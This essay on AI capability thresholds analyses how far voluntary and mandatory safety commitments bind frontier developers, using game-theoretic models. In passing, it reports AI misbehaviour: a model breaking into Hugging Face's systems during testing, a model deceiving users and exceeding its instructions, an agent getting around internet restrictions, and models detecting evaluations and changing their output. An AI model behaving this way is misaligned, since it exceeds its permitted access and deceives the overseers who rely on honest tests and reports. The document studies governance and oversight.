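# Voluntary and mandatory capability thresholds: can a declared line constrain AI developers?

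## What capability thresholds are and what can follow when one is crossed

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer says it will take more care. The developer names the level in advance, usually before it has a model that can reach it. Most companies that set thresholds are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others. Their thresholds mostly concern help with biological weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research.

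For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help. (Security researchers call these flaws zero-days because the defenders have had zero days to fix them.) The second is that the model, given only a broad goal, can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

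If a model meets this definition, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y will be in place, or we will wait". A safety framework is the document in which a company publishes its thresholds and what it will do at each. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

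OpenAI has in mind harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can measure the probability of such an event directly. Pistillo (2025) writes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that companies use capability as a proxy for risk, presuming that a model with certain abilities and no protective measures would be intolerably dangerous.

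### The four parts of a threshold rule

A capability threshold rule has four parts: the line, the test that shows a model has crossed it, the required response, and whoever can compel that response. A rule can be strong in some of these parts and weak in others.

Two honest engineers could disagree about how many systems count as "many" in OpenAI's Critical definition, and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". Pistillo collects similar complaints from other researchers, including that observers could reasonably differ over what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons meant in OpenAI's first framework. The UK government's science department has recommended a stricter standard, under which several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. OpenAI's Critical definition probably falls short of that standard, though it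 is much more concrete than "meaningfully improved assistance".

To test whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, each with a score fixed beforehand that indicates a possible crossing. It can then order "deep dives", which include attacks by human experts and laboratory studies by outside evaluators. The evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats every result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better way to draw that ability out. It makes the final decision using "holistic judgment".

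A test can also be inconclusive. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. By 1 September, the date of its *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra did have it. A threshold rule therefore needs to specify what happens when the result is uncertain. If only a confirmed crossing triggers the response, the developer has a reason to leave the question open, but if "cannot rule out" is enough, the rule will delay some harmless models.

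The response to crossing a threshold may be added safeguards, a halt, a report, or an application for permission. OpenAI's halt lasts until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards. Read literally, this means it could end the halt by writing a document. Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI sets itself a stricter requirement, to have safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a Critical model.

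Under OpenAI's framework, only the company's own staff and board can compel the response to a crossed threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI can also change the terms. A competitor clause lets it lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI can also revise the framework itself. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it was in the middle of a rewrite when models reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

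### Five degrees of bindingness

Threshold rules differ most in how firmly they bind the developer. They can be sorted into five levels, from a threshold that requires no response when crossed to one that nobody may cross without permission.

The weakest kind is a warning threshold, which requires no response when a model crosses it. The lower levels of OpenAI's old risk scale came close to this. OpenAI rated two of its 2024 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, as "medium" risk because they could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework because, it said, they "were not operationally involved" in its work. A warning may still have some effect, because it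 informs employees, governments and the public, who can then decide whether to act.

Under a slightly firmer arrangement, the developer chooses its response when a threshold is crossed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented its framework as an outline of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves it free not to use them. Other passages go further, and METR counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release.

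Meta instead says "we will stop development" if it finds that a model has reached its critical risk threshold and it cannot mitigate the risk. Taken by itself, this public promise is backed only by Meta's reputation with the people it hires and sells to. Defenders of voluntary commitments think that reputation matters a lot. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way it might work. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice there, Dario Amodei, who runs the company, asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. He gives no figures and is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is believable and does not require a statute.

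Law can turn such a promise into a duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and "comply with" it. The company still chooses the threshold and the response, but because the state enforces those choices, a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less. Whether a promise is enforceable may also depend on which document contains it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, while describing the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". That description does not make clear whether the promise to halt at Critical is enforceable.

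The strongest consequence is a ban that lasts until an authority consents. In the United States, for example, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. Amodei wants something close to this for AI. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he proposes legislation that would let authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without safety and security standards to match. On this account, unlike a new drug, a model could go ahead if the authority did nothing.

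### How the companies came to publish thresholds

METR put the idea forward in 2023, and Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December.

Setting thresholds went from the habit of a few companies to something like an industry norm on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories listed in AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, include the American leaders as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. Each company undertook to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The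 strongest commitment applies when mitigation fails. According to the British government's summary, quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), the companies committed "in the most extreme circumstances" to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

That wording covers development as well as release, so a company that kept an intolerably risky model in its own laboratory would still be in breach. It also depends on thresholds that somebody has to set, and accounts differ on who sets them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies would define them in coordination with governments and others, and called them "agreed-upon". The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, interpreted the commitment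 to mean that each company would publish the thresholds that it deemed intolerable itself. The companies' later frameworks fit the law firm's interpretation better, since each sets its own thresholds. However, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The signatories agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed after Seoul. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. Ten of them are among the original sixteen signatories. The other six original signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not on METR's list.

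Not every framework sets both capability thresholds and conditions for halting. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI have thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but METR records no condition under which either would halt development. These counts describe what the documents contain and do not show whether any company has acted on them.

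### Thresholds of compute and thresholds of capability

Laws on AI often use another sort of line, which measures the computing that went into a model instead of what the model can do. The unit is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For a standard language model a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data thus takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the line in the European Union's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model presumptively poses systemic risk past 10²⁵ operations, and below the one in California's Senate Bill 53, which covers models past 10²⁶.

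A compute threshold leaves little to argue about, because a developer knows the figure before training starts and an outsider can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. Pistillo cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several benchmarks after a training run that cost under $6 million.

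A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about than a compute threshold is, but it is subject to all the testing difficulties described above. It also comes late, because a test can show a crossing only once the developer has a fully or partly trained model with the dangerous ability. OpenAI tries to address this by extending its Critical duties to models that it forecasts will reach the Critical level. Lawmakers can use compute and capability thresholds together. In California, compute helps determine which companies the statute covers, and those companies then describe their own capability thresholds.

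### Development, internal use and release

The response to a crossed threshold can take effect at different stages of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which staff train and test the model in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which outsiders get access to it. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

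OpenAI's requirements apply at different stages depending on the capability level and category. A model that reaches High (the level below Critical) in biology needs safeguards against misuse before release. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model that reaches Critical in any category faces limits during development. High models also need security controls during development, mainly because a thief could use stolen weights even if the model had not been released.

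Limits on release are the most visible and the easiest for an outsider to check, but they don't prevent harm before release. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. No restriction on sales would have prevented that. Limits on development cover more, but a company also has the most to lose from them, since a delay pushes back the model and everything the company would have built on it. A developer might therefore keep a promise about release but balk at one about training.

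When a frontier developer's own tests show that one of its models has crossed a threshold it published, does the developer delay, restrict or protect the model in ways it would not have chosen without the threshold? And how far does the answer change when somebody outside the company can compel the response? A threshold constrains a developer only if it imposes a burden the developer would not otherwise bear, at a time when its rivals may not be bearing it. Safeguards that customers would have demanded anyway do not count, and neither does a pause when the company had nothing ready to ship.

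## The argument that a threshold without a required response is empty

The case against warning thresholds is short enough to set out in two premises and a conclusion.

1. A developer proceeds with a model whenever proceeding pays it more than waiting.
2. A warning threshold changes neither what the developer gets from proceeding nor what it gets from waiting.
3. So a warning threshold does not change whether the developer proceeds.

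"Pays" has to cover more than money here, including the developer's own fear of an accident and its wish to keep the respect of its staff. On that broad reading, the first premise is close to true by definition, so the argument depends on the second.

Most people who argue this way about AI object more broadly to promises that do contain a required response but that nobody outside the company can enforce. When Amodei published his proposals for legislation on 30 November 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered that blog posts are nice but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Freese (2026) gives the reasoning behind such replies in *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism*. The company that builds the model also defines the threshold, judges whether the model has crossed it, pays for stopping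 and decides what happens next. Freese thinks this may work well as long as safety and profit favor the same decision, and would still rather have the promises than not.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a similar complaint about the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* (2026), she said the accord lets the companies define safety for themselves and sets out no consequences for a breach. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* (2026) makes the same point, writing that "consent is not authority". A year earlier, Ayobami (2025) had observed in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that nothing compels the companies to follow their own frameworks.

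Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test from political theory, under which a body is accountable if others can see what it does, make it justify itself before a competent forum, and impose consequences. Rost rates the companies' voluntary commitments as failing all three conditions, though these are one analyst's ratings and Rost asks others to check them. If the critics are right about promises, their argument applies more strongly to a warning threshold, which contains no promise.

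### The developer's choice as an inequality

The first premise can be written as a rule. The developer proceeds if

$$B > pR + qF$$

where *B* is the gain from not waiting, *p* the chance that outsiders notice, *R* the reputational loss if they do, *q* the chance of enforcement and *F* the penalty. The developer's own fear of an accident counts against *B*.

Suppose releasing a model two months early is worth $400 million to a developer. The table shows what the developer might choose under no rule and under each of the five degrees of bindingness. All figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

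| Rule | *pR* | *qF* | Expected cost of proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0 | 20 | Proceed |
| Warning threshold | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0 | 20 | Proceed |
| Response at the developer's discretion | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | 0 | 30 | Proceed |
| Public promise | 0.5 × 400 = 200 | 0 | 200 | Proceed |
| Promise that the state can enforce | 200 | 0.5 × 200 = 100 | 300 | Proceed |
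| Ban until an authority consents | 200 | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | 1,100 | Wait |

The second row is the same as the first because the second premise says so. A public promise raises *R*, since the company now stands accused of breaking its word as well as of recklessness, and it probably raises *p*, since outsiders know what to look for. Enforcement by the state adds *q* and *F*. A ban raises both of them further: an unlicensed release is hard to hide, and the penalty can include losing the right to sell the model. (For a model that the company only uses internally, *q* would be a good deal lower.)

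With a 50% chance of notice, a promise alone stops this developer once the reputational loss exceeds $800 million. If the loss is only $400 million, legal penalties have to add the other $200 million of expected cost, so at a 50% chance of enforcement the penalty must exceed $400 million. A mandatory rule can therefore be too weak, and a voluntary one can be strong enough if the developer has a lot of reputation to lose. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, thought that a pledge to pause raised the reputational stakes for Anthropic. They also thought the company was unlikely to pause, which amounts to a guess that *B* was larger than those stakes.

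Developers do sometimes hold back when nobody makes them. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which its *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says came "at a real competitive cost". Later that month it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had deceived users about its actions and gone beyond its instructions in internal tests. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described that decision as the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, *B* was small and OpenAI lost little by waiting. The earlier pause is harder to explain that way, but it followed an incident in which an agent got around the company's internet restrictions. Neither case shows that a warning threshold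 changed a developer's decision.

### Why a promise made early may not hold later

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, how a plan can be the best option when it is made but not when it is time to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. If people build anyway, protecting their houses becomes the sensible choice. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

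A promise to halt at a threshold has the same structure. It demands little of the company in the year it is made, when no model is close to the line, and it immediately helps the company recruit and earn goodwill. By the time a model crosses the line, the company has already had most of those benefits, and only the burden of halting remains. Anyone who foresees this will discount the promise from the start. Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to make rules slow and difficult to change. A developer could apply it by stating in its framework that any loosening takes effect only after, say, six months.

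Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a more drastic remedy, in which a person changes their own payoffs. A house buyer can convince the seller that he won't go above a certain price by making an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't. If he then pays more, he also loses the bet. The tactic works only if the seller can see the commitment and the buyer can't quietly undo it. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a bond that it forfeits if it proceeds, or a contract that lets customers leave without charge. Either would create a *qF* term in the inequality without a statute. A developer that declares only a warning threshold stakes nothing of this kind, so on Schelling's account the threshold does not bind it.

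### When a costless message still carries information

A message can be useful even if it binds nobody. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and who can say anything at no cost. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They found that the sender will not report exactly what it knows. It reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the ranges can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer. (The theorem stands, though Kono and Kandori (2021) had to correct its proof.)

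A simple case shows why this matters for thresholds. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows it. Outsiders want the strictness of their response to equal the danger, so a danger of 0.6 would get a strictness of 0.6. The developer wants a response milder by an amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

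An exact report can't be credible here, because a developer whom outsiders believed would shade every number down by *b*. A report of "crossed" or "not crossed" can be. If the line is at *x*, outsiders respond to each report with the average danger it implies, which is *x*/2 below the line and (1 + *x*)/2 above it. A developer exactly at the line must find the two responses equally good, so the response it wants has to lie halfway between them:

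$$x - b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad x = \frac{1}{2} + 2b$$

With *b* = 0.1, the line falls at 0.7, and outsiders respond with 0.85 if a developer reports crossing it and 0.35 if not. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.8 wants a response of 0.7. Even with no penalty for lying, it reports the crossing truthfully, because 0.85 is closer to 0.7 than 0.35 is. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the line moves up to 1, no developer reports a crossing, and outsiders learn nothing from the message.

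A threshold with no required response can carry real information if the developer would itself want a strict response to a very dangerous model. That seems plausible for the worst cases, since no company wants a massacre traced to its product, but less plausible for the question of whether to wait another two months. The line also ends up above the 0.5 that outsiders would choose. According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender and receiver can communicate fully if they have the same interests, and not at all if their interests are directly opposed.

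### What a warning can do without a penalty

The model contradicts the second premise, but only because somebody responds to the message. If outsiders do nothing regardless of what they hear, the warning is empty again. A response might come about in at least three ways.

Even without a required response, a declared crossing alerts people who might act on it. Governments need the legal power to act, and some lack it. Rost notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, cannot block a release it considers unsafe. Customers need contract terms that let them react, and The AI Monitor suggests notice of model changes, audit rights and the ability to go back to an earlier version. Staff need to hear about the crossing and have somewhere to take a complaint. The AI Monitor, though sceptical, grants that voluntary commitments "give employees language to use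 when leadership drifts".

All of these people also need to believe the warning. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise responsible scaling policies and now works on Anthropic's, thinks this is where the early hopes for thresholds went wrong. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes a "grey zone" where a company can no longer show that a risk is low, but nobody can yet show that it is high. Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that warns of danger inside that zone may seem to be raising a false alarm.

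Even prominent public warnings may lead to little action. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned to air his fears about AI, and many public warnings followed. Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman agreed. The White House accord came two weeks later and, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out to readers in remarks quoted by Nautilus, contained nothing about pace.

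A threshold can also establish a standard inside the company before much money depends on it. This affects *B* in the inequality, because a company that has prepared its safeguards early loses less time by insisting on them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's policy produced stronger defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) than the company would otherwise have built. Those defences needed work from many departments with different priorities. Engineers had to build filters into the product and keep their running costs low, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. Because the goal was public, everyone knew that the leadership wanted this done. When somebody proposed loosening the filters, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next published report.

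Karnofsky is describing his own employer and his own project, and he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The policy also had a required response, so it was more than a warning threshold. He would reply that it worked mostly through shared knowledge of the goal and the embarrassment of missing it, and less through the threat to stop training. If he is right, a weaker document could have much of the same effect. It would need a target that staff think they can reach, someone senior in charge of it, and at least some employees who care. He says the approach worked badly for the more demanding safeguards Anthropic had set for later models, which seemed out of reach.

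Finally, regulators can copy a company's text. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In Karnofsky's experience, lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do, because they worry about what is feasible. Ayobami offers a precedent from American banking. Before the 2008 crisis, banks wrote the scenarios they used to test their own resilience. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve wrote them, though banks could still use their own models to work out the effects.

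It took a financial crisis to get that law passed. A legislature that models a statute on a company's text can also copy only what the text contains, so if it names a threshold and no response, the statute will require companies only to name thresholds. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no law had come close to requiring a pause or any specific ambitious safeguard. By the end of November Amodei was asking Congress for mandatory thresholds, so this route now looks more promising, but a chief executive's proposal is still far from becoming law.

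### The incentive not to declare a crossing

The best defence of thresholds that require no response starts from the fact that developers usually decide for themselves whether their models have crossed them. If crossing a threshold triggers a burdensome response, the developer has a reason to find that its model hasn't crossed it. This can happen without lying, because test results are often ambiguous and people who would lose a lot under one interpretation tend to believe the other. A strict rule may then fail to restrain the developer, because no crossing is ever declared, and also lead outsiders to think the model is safer than it is. A threshold that requires no response at least leaves the developer free to report what it found.

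Karnofsky reports experiencing this at Anthropic, whose earlier policy would have required a unilateral halt or slowdown after some crossings. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. He is one insider supporting a change he had led, but he was also admitting a weakness in his own company's judgement, which people seldom do for advantage. Williams and Freund also accept the point.

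The trade-off fits a second inequality. The developer keeps quiet if

$$C > dL$$

where *C* is the cost of the response that a declaration would trigger, *d* the chance that somebody discovers an undeclared crossing, and *L* the loss if they do. Take invented figures again, with *L* at $1,000 million and *d* at 10%, so that silence has an expected cost of $100 million. A developer facing a $400 million delay keeps quiet. One that faces only $20 million of awkward publicity declares.

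This candour depends on how others respond to the reports. If governments respond to declared crossings with restrictions, or customers respond by leaving, *C* is no longer small and developers again have an incentive not to report honestly. A threshold without a required response gets honest reports most reliably when nobody acts on them, which is also when they are least useful. Defenders of such thresholds can answer that some uses of a report, such as planning defences against the new ability, do not harm the developer.

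Outside testing raises *d*. If independent testers would catch 60% of undeclared crossings, silence costs an expected $600 million, so the developer declares despite the $400 million delay. The painless line then loses its main advantage and still doesn't restrain the developer. The case for attaching a costly response to a threshold is therefore much stronger when someone other than the developer does the measuring.

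Testing can help even if the developer chooses which results to publish. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which a sender can lie freely, with verifiable disclosure, in which it can withhold information but not falsify it. Under verifiable disclosure, silence becomes suspicious because developers with good results publish them, those with middling results publish to avoid being taken for the worst, and only the worst have a reason to stay silent. But this works only if outsiders know that there was something to publish. When a company declines to give the UK institute early access to a model, Rost writes, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. A modest law requiring disclosure of such refusals would make it much easier for outsiders to interpret a developer's silence.

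Good testers are scarce. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. A body funded by its members would have to show that it could deliver bad news to them. Karnofsky wants reviewers with no financial or social ties to the company, but says they are hard to find because so many people in AI safety know each other. He also worries that a careless reviewer could do harm, since the company would struggle to rebut a public verdict without revealing secrets. Rost cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their output. Given these problems, a realistic *d* may be well short of 60%.

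### Vague and movable lines

Both inequalities assume that there is a fact about whether the model has crossed the line. Vague wording, such as OpenAI's old "meaningfully improved assistance", weakens that assumption. The lines also differ between companies. Ayobami notes that Meta acts only when a model has every ability needed for a given attack, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act when it has some of them. Two similar models could therefore be treated differently at different companies. Vagueness lowers *p*, because a critic can't show that a company has broken its commitment, and it lowers *q*, because a regulator would struggle to prove a breach in court. It also makes a warning threshold less useful, because a warning is hard to interpret when its meaning depends on which company gives it.

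Ayobami proposes that regulators list tasks for each level of risk, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and fix in advance what a developer must do when its model can perform any of them. OpenAI has instead suggested a shared metric, perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, for use alongside other evaluations. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree before each threshold on the monitoring improvements they would need to cross it. A number is harder to dispute than "meaningfully improved assistance", but it is less directly related to the harm people fear, a long-standing problem with compute thresholds.

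A developer that finds its line inconvenient can also move it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post objected, "That's not how commitments work." If the company can revise the promise whenever it likes, it is restrained only by the difficulty of revising the promise or the consequences of breaking it, whichever is the weaker deterrent. Karnofsky answers that revising was far from easy. He began to push for the new policy in February 2025 and got it a year later, after what he calls a very long and effortful process. That is roughly the friction that Kydland and Prescott recommended, although a year's delay offers little protection if the company can foresee reaching the threshold a year ahead.

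He also argues that some thresholds should change over time. A company that fixes its safeguards years in advance may spend heavily on the wrong ones, while its staff learn to satisfy the letter of the rule and resent the rest. That is a reason to let somebody revise thresholds as knowledge improves, whether they are set by statute or company policy. It is a weaker reason to give that decision to the company that the threshold is about to stop. A law that enforces the latest version of a company's own policy has the same weakness, because the company can reduce its expected penalty by editing the policy.

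## Why a developer is unlikely to slow down alone: models of the AI race

A two-month pause hurts a developer badly if its rivals use the time to overtake it, but hardly at all if they pause too. In many models of the AI race, a developer acting alone has little reason to slow down. The models differ on whether several developers could slow down together without a government forcing them to.

### Two developers and two payoff tables

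*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a simple game in which two companies race for a number of rounds that neither knows in advance. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, a company that takes the safe option in a round moves forward one step and pays a cost, while one that takes the unsafe option moves one and a half steps but adds to its risk of a setback. The company ahead at the end wins a prize, or the two share it if they are level. A winner that took the unsafe option may then suffer the setback and lose everything.

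Suppose each developer either holds back in every round or races in every round, and racing throughout carries a 20% chance of a setback. These are the average payoffs, with the developer's listed first and its rival's second.

| 20% risk | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 59, 59 | 5.4, 97.3 |
| Developer races | 97.3, 5.4 | 54.4, 54.4 |

A company earns more by racing whatever its rival does: 97.3 instead of 59 if the rival holds back, and 54.4 instead of 5.4 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 54.4 each, although each would get 59 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back achieves nothing here, even if the rival believes it, because the rival would still earn more by racing.

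At a 70% risk, the payoffs from racing shrink and the game changes.

| 70% risk | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 59, 59 | 5.4, 36.5 |
| Developer races | 36.5, 5.4 | 20.4, 20.4 |

Now each company does best by copying the other. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each could catch a hare alone. A company with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to hold back too.

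In this game, there is no dilemma when the risk is below about 13%, because both companies do better if both race. From there up to a risk of 51.5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It then becomes a stag hunt, in which a company does better by holding back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Just above 51.5%, it needs a lot of confidence (about 85% at a risk of 55%). Above 92.1%, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

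Whether a threshold needs a penalty behind it depends on which of these games developers are playing. In a stag hunt, assurance that the others will hold back can be enough. Even a warning threshold might help, if every developer took its crossing to mean that the risk was now too high for anyone to want to race while the others held back. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. In the first table, a penalty of just over 38.3 for racing would make a company prefer to hold back if its rival did. If its rival raced, the company would still prefer to race until the penalty reached 49. A penalty between those figures turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so each company still needs assurance that the other will hold back.

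In this game, the setback hits only the company that cut corners, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably hit its careful rival too. If it did, and if it were as likely with one company racing as with both, holding back while a rival raced would protect nobody. A company in that position would do better to race too, unless catastrophe was certain.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four of them would change values in the first table. A larger shared gain from cooperating raises the 59 that each company gets when both cooperate. Less exposure to a rival's cheating raises the 5.4 that a company gets when it cooperates and its rival cheats, and a smaller advantage from cheating lowers the 97.3 that the cheater gets. A larger shared loss from mutual racing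 lowers the 54.4 that each gets when both race. The fifth, trust, raises the probability that each company assigns to the other's restraint. Reducing exposure does not end a prisoner's dilemma by itself, because a company whose rival cooperates still gets 97.3 by cheating and 59 by cooperating.

Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, also doubt that being first must bring a large advantage. A company that enters a market late can build on the leader's research and knows more about what customers and regulators want. If these benefits outweigh those of being first, companies have little reason to race.

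### Whether racing is in a developer's own interest

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argues that people are too quick to assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anybody wants to eat it. Similarly, she argues, if an AI system would probably ruin its makers, they have no deep economic incentive to build it. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), written for Time, she addresses the worry that if a careful laboratory pauses, a reckless one will get there first. She replies that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win this one. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, still holds that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly".

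Grace thinks the risk from the most dangerous systems is well above the point where the prisoner's dilemma in the tables ends. But developers act on the risk they believe in, and Grace allows that they may be wrong about it, or may care more about a shot at scientific success than about later harms. One optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose one company puts the risk at 70% and its rival at 20%. The rival races whatever the other company does. The worried company, seeing this, compares 20.4 with 5.4 and races too.

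Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning. These cases are good evidence against the idea that a profitable technology is unstoppable. They are weaker evidence that a company would slow down alone, since several of them, including the vaccine ban, involved an authority that could forbid the work. The moratorium that early recombinant DNA researchers organised among themselves is a closer precedent for voluntary thresholds.

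*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If a rival's choice tends to follow one's own, the relevant comparison in the first table is between 59 and 54.4, which favours restraint.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The payoff tables treat the two companies as equals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams of different ability, in which caution slows a team down. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The larger *μ* is, the more capability matters compared with recklessness.

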